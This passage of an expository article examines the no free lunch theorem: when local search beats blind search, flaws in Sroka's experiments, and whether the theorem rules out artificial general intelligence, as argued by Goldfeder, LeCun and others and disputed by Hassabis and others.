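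However, the theorem does not show that such functions arise in practice. The new optimum is a needle whose position is unrelated to the values around it. In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, Droste and colleagues conclude that search methods succeed only on functions "giving the right hints".

### When local search beats blind search

The most familiar hint is that neighbouring points have similar values. Streeter reports that Christensen and Oppacher (2001) proved that a simple algorithm called SUBMEDIAN-SEEKER outperforms random search under a version of this assumption. The algorithm samples the neighbours of points whose values are better than the median and otherwise samples at random.

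*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (Wallace, 2021) gives more general conditions under which a random neighbour of the current point is more likely to improve on it than a random point from the whole space. Suppose the current point has cost k, where lower costs are better and the best possible cost is 0.

The first condition is that neighbours are more likely than points in general to have costs close to k. More precisely, Wallace takes the ratio of each cost's probability among the neighbours to its probability in the whole space. This ratio must increase as the cost gets closer to k, and the increase must be at least as large for better costs as for worse ones. The second condition is that costs become rarer towards the optimum, at least over the range from 2k down to 0. All the better costs are within k of the current one, while many of the worse costs are further away,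 so favouring nearby costs makes an improvement more likely.

Many practical problems meet the first condition because their cost is a sum of many small terms. Wallace gives the example of a satisfiability problem with 100 variables and three per clause. Changing one variable leaves about 97% of the clauses unchanged, so the total cost changes little. In the travelling salesman problem, replacing two or three links of a tour leaves the rest of its length unchanged.

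The second condition excludes very poor starting points, from which local search is unlikely to improve any faster than blind search. Even from a good starting point, a neighbour may be only slightly better, while blind search occasionally finds a much better point. Wallace therefore proves separately that a sequence of local steps is likely to improve more than a sequence of blind ones. In Wallace's experiments, the benefit of local search varied greatly with how well the problems met the conditions.

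Wallace also considers the set of all reshufflings of a single function. Reshuffling doesn't change how often each value occurs, but the set is closed under permutation, so no local search beats blind search on it. The advantage of local search therefore comes from how the values are arranged, not from how often each one occurs.

### Sroka's experiments

Sroka compared the 24 fixed orders on the sixteen functions from four points to {0,1} by counting the evaluations each order needed to find a 0, with four counted for the function that has none. Every order needed 30 evaluations in total. This agrees with the formula for the mean search time, which gives totals of 1 for the function with four 0s, 5 for the four functions with three, 10 for the six with two and 10 for the four with one. The function without a 0 adds the other 4.

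For the two altered benchmarks, Sroka dropped the two constant functions and replaced the other fourteen with sums and differences of the originals. Sroka scored each order on each function, from 1 if it found a 0 at the first evaluation down to 0 if it needed all four. The average score fell by about 0.33 on one altered benchmark and 0.34 on the other. The changes differed between orders. For example, on the altered version of 1000, scores fell sharply for roughly the last sixteen of the 24 orders, while on the altered version of 0001, they fell for the first sixteen and rose for some of the later ones.

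Sroka reports a highly significant statistical test (F = 110.68, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), but it compares the average scores of the three benchmarks and does not test whether any order is better than another. At least one score is also wrong. Sroka reports that the order 1, 3, 4, 2 needs three evaluations on the sum of 0010 and 1001 but four on 1011, which is the same function. The correct number is four. The order needs one evaluation on 0010 and two on 1001, so Sroka appears to have added these counts instead of running the search on the sum.

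The sums and differences in the altered benchmarks are among the original sixteen functions, so actually searching them would take as many evaluations as before. The reported changes in ranking are therefore probably an effect of the arithmetic, and not good evidence that the altered benchmarks favour some orders. Sroka is also inconsistent about whether these benchmarks are still closed. If they were closed and every function were equally likely, all orders would have the same average.

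Sroka also sampled larger problems, with n = 10, 30, 50 and 100, allowing four evaluations per search. The functions were balanced, with about as many 0s as 1s; unbalanced, with at least 91% of their values equal; or symmetric, depending only on the number of 1s in the input. For n = 30, the best and worst of ten orders differed by 22 to 30 percentage points.

The sets of balanced and unbalanced functions are both closed under permutation, because their definitions refer only to how often each value occurs. All orders must perform equally well over each whole set, so the gaps that Sroka found there must come from which functions were sampled. For n = 30, the sample had about sixteen functions of each kind. The set of symmetric functions is not closed under permutation, so some orders could perform better over the whole set, but for n = 100 Sroka tested only one such function, with three orders.

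## The theorem as an argument against general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human beings across a wide range of tasks, although Sullivan notes that the definition varies (*Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025). Some researchers argue that no free lunch makes such a system impossible, or at least that "general" is the wrong word for it. The sharpened theorem can be used to check this argument because it specifies which sets of tasks have a no-free-lunch result.

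### The argument and its proponents

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research should give up AGI as its goal. They write that definitions of AGI that claim true generality "fall prey" to no free lunch, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. They restate the point in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. They conclude that AGI is not feasible if its scope is anything computable.

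Blake Richards, a neuroscience and AI researcher at McGill University, gave a more cautious version of the argument in a 2022 interview. Richards said the theorem proves that AGI cannot exist if AGI means a system that is good at literally everything. But Richards added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about. Richards still doubted that a single system would ever predict protein folding, manage traffic and hold a conversation. The doubt was based on results for Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, in which Richards saw better transfer from training within a domain than from training across all of them.

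In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the no free lunch theorem to argue against the idea that AGI is the capacity to learn any task from data. All learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions, so any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks. Majumdar therefore defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a scoring rule and a budget of resources.

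The proof that the distribution matters needs only one task on which a system scores well and another on which it scores badly, not the no free lunch theorem. The system can count as AGI if all the probability is on the first task, but not if it is all on the second. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average over all distributions is its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers from this that no threshold for average performance can define AGI independently of the distribution. That does not follow, because a system that scores at least 0.9 on every task averages at least 0.9 under every distribution.

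### The missing premise

In terms of search, the argument against AGI has the following steps:

1. A generally intelligent system performs better on average than its rivals, including random search, over all the tasks in its scope.
2. If every task is exactly as likely as each of its reshufflings, all systems have the same average performance.
3. Therefore no system is generally intelligent.

Step 2 is the no free lunch theorem for unequal probabilities. The conclusion needs a further premise, that every task in the system's scope is as likely as each of its reshufflings. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 1997 theorem, which satisfies this premise because it averages over all functions with equal weights. Anyone who applies the argument to a narrower range of tasks has to defend the premise separately. For the paper mill, the premise would mean that a cost table in which neighbouring dial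 settings have unrelated costs is as likely as the mill's actual table.

Step 1 is also open to question, because it defines intelligence by comparison with rivals. The set of all functions on twenty points with exactly ten 1s is closed under permutation, so all algorithms perform equally well on it, yet each finds a 1 quickly, after about 1.9 evaluations on average. An algorithm can therefore meet a definition like Majumdar's, which requires scores above fixed thresholds, on a closed set if the tasks are easy enough.

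The theorem also assumes that a searcher learns about a function only by evaluating points. People and AI models usually get a description of the task as well. Someone who knows that the numbers are the costs of making paper can rule out nearly all possible tables before running the mill.

### Three meanings of "general"

No system can be general in the sense of beating every rival on every function, but proving this doesn't require the full no free lunch theorem. A deterministic search algorithm always starts at the same point. If the best point is somewhere else, an algorithm that starts at the best point is faster, so two functions with different best points are enough to rule out a universal winner. Goldfeder and colleagues' summary, that no algorithm works best for every problem, excludes only this kind of generality. The same limit applies to narrow systems. For almost any chess position,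 some program finds the best move sooner than the strongest chess engine, if only because it always tries that move first.

"General" could also mean better than average over all functions, each weighted equally. The 1997 theorem rules this out, since all algorithms have the same average. But AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that the tasks on which a good algorithm does worse may be completely random or designed to trick it. Doing worse on those tasks doesn't matter in practice.

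Most people want AGI to perform well across the tasks the world presents. AISafety.info argues that AGI has to work only in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure. The forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* concedes that no intelligence can act intelligently in all possible universes, but says it does not have to. The theorem applies to this kind of generality only if the missing premise holds, which is that the set of these tasks is closed under permutation. A limit on how steeply values change between neighbouring points is enough to make that premise false.

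If the set of the world's tasks is not closed under permutation, the theorem guarantees only that some algorithms perform better than others on it, which does not establish that AGI is possible. How well a single system can do on those tasks depends on what they have in common.

### Anything computable

Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable. On a finite search space, every function is computable, because a program can store its table of values. The set of computable functions is therefore the set of all functions, which is closed under permutation, so no algorithm beats any other on average when the functions are weighted equally.

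On an infinite space, however, the set of computable functions is not closed under permutation. The function that is 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones is computable, but permuting its inputs gives uncountably many functions. There are only countably many programs, so most of these functions are not computable.

Even on a finite space, the result requires equal weights within each permutation class. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible, adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. For objective functions, these weights violate this condition on large enough spaces.

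The weights also affect the argument about energy. Their sum is finite, so a finite number of environments account for 99% of the total weight, or any other share below 100%. An agent could come close to the highest possible score by doing well in those environments alone. There may be far too many of them for any real machine, but the energy available for each need not approach zero. Legg and Hutter's measure also allows degrees of intelligence, so an agent can score higher than another without mastering every environment.

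Their environments also differ from objective functions because an action can change what happens later and permanently rule out some options, as when a robot falls down the stairs. In black-box search, the function stays fixed and the searcher can evaluate any point next. A theorem about reshuffling a fixed table of values therefore does not transfer directly to interactive environments. An equivalent result would need its own condition on the environments and their probabilities.

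### LeCun, Hassabis and human generality

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that no free lunch applies in practice, since any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, the standard idealised computers, and can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

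Generality in this sense is compatible with no free lunch, but it is a weak requirement. With enough evaluations, every search algorithm, even one that visits the points in alphabetical order, finds the best point of every function on a finite space. Intelligence presumably involves finding good answers much sooner, and how soon a system finds them depends on which tasks it is given.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that, with finite memory, time and attention, people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", even if their brains are approximately Turing machines. LeCun has used the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, as an illustration. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2 raised to that number ways to sort them into two groups. A brain with b bits of memory can represent at most 2^b of these ways, a vanishingly small fraction.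 The count is correct, but it gives every way of sorting the signals the same weight, and nearly all of them are patternless, so it does not show what share of the problems that actually arise people can handle.

*What are the "no free lunch" theorems?*, another version of the AISafety.info article, objects that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out human intelligence. This does not persuade LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player, plays badly by the standards of computers. Hassabis had replied to LeCun's remarks on chess that it is amazing humans could invent the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

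The objection does show that the argument cannot limit AI to the human level, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not claim such a limit. They propose a new goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which means a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Many definitions of AGI are less demanding. Much of their dispute with Hassabis is therefore about whether to call such a system general.

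### Finite resources

Researchers also disagree about how to build such systems. Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds proteins and also folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task. They argue from limited resources, which is separate from the no free lunch argument. The theorem accounts for the number of evaluations but not for energy, memory or computing time. On a closed set of equally likely tasks, it even undermines the case for specialisation, because an algorithm designed for that set does no better on it than any other.

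The resource argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each need one unit of training, and half of that training is the same for all ten. Ten specialists need 10 units, while one system that learns the common part once needs 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 units. If the tasks interfere, one system may need more than 10. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can harm performance when they compete for the model's capacity.

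Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as evidence for specialisation, because it made large gains in predicting protein structures with an architecture and training designed for that task. LeCun (2026) also remarked that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, but mentioned the hope that later ones will be more generic. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite models that send each query to a specialised part of the network. But such a model is still one system, so routing is also a way to build a broad system out of narrow parts.

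The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* accepts that a specialised algorithm can probably beat a general one on any given task when both have the same resources. It adds that the gap may be tiny, since no program can do arithmetic more accurately than 100% of the time, and that with more resources one system can include many specialised algorithms. One commenter describes a chess program that saves time by storing good opening moves. A general program that knew the rules could compute and store the same table, but no program can store tables for every possible game. How much a system loses by being general should therefore be measured by giving general and specialised systems the same resources and comparing them on the same tasks.

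### The supervised-learning version

Arguments about AGI often cite a different no free lunch theorem, which concerns supervised learning. A supervised learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short version. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with those labels, and for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign it any given label. So if all functions are equally likely, each possible label for an unseen input has probability 1/k, whatever the learner has seen.

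In their example, the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the nineteen possible labels for 0, including the obvious guess, 0. One such function is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, which gives 0 the label 9.

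The uniform assumption is stronger than closure under permutation, the condition for search. A set of functions can have a no-free-lunch result for search and still allow some learners to predict far better than others. For example, no search algorithm has an advantage on the needle-in-a-haystack functions, each of which is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. But if there are a million points, a learner that always predicts 0 is wrong at only one of them, while a learner that always predicts 1 is wrong at 999,999.

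### Whether real data fit the uniform assumption

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested the uniform assumption by compressing labels. A trained classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method uses these probabilities to encode the correct labels, with shorter codes for more probable labels. If this code, the compressed classifier and the decoding program are together much shorter than a plain list of the labels, the labels are very unlikely to be uniformly random. For uniformly random labels, the probability of saving 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

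Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried and of two standard image datasets. For the images, they rejected the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence. They conclude that the theorems are not directly relevant to building real models and should not be used as an argument against automating machine learning or science.

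Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one model can handle many kinds of task, since compressible data alone do not show this. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks performed well even though they are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of the columns of a table. A bound on their error rates, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual rates. This suggests that a preference for simple functions explains most of their success.

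The language model GPT-3 showed a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple sequences.

Even if different tasks need different models, a program can choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that when a program picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, the chosen model's validation error differs from its error on new examples by less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99%. The bound applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the validation examples, and it does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

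Unlike the theorem, these experiments measure how one kind of model performs on different kinds of task, so they are relevant to breadth. But they cover only datasets that people had already collected, and classification is a small part of what AGI would have to do. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure.

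### Where an inductive bias comes from

The surviving part of the argument against AGI is that an algorithm's advantage over others depends on regularities in the tasks, and therefore on an inductive bias that fits them. Hassabis accepts this, as do Goldfeder and colleagues. Ebtekar and colleagues ask how a learner could acquire such a bias, since justifying it by past success would be circular. If all sequences of tasks are equally likely, the tasks a learner has already met provide no information about the next one.

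They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the creatures are given a number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days with different numbers have a one in nineteen chance of surviving a fourth number, the same as the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real evolution did not start from a uniform population, because molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones.

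They agree with Goldblum and colleagues that simplicity matters, but object that description length depends on the choice of programming language. They instead favour short programs that can draw on all the information already available to the learner. Their method, a form of Solomonoff induction, combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. A predictor's loss at each step is larger the less probability it gave to what happened. If a program has weight w, the combined predictor's total loss exceeds that program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. One predictor can therefore do nearly as well as each of a vast number of specialists on that specialist's own data.

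No computer can run the full method, and even a finite version must run many programs, so limited resources still matter. The guarantee also concerns prediction, not search, and the bounds that Everitt and colleagues proved for search under the universal prior still apply.
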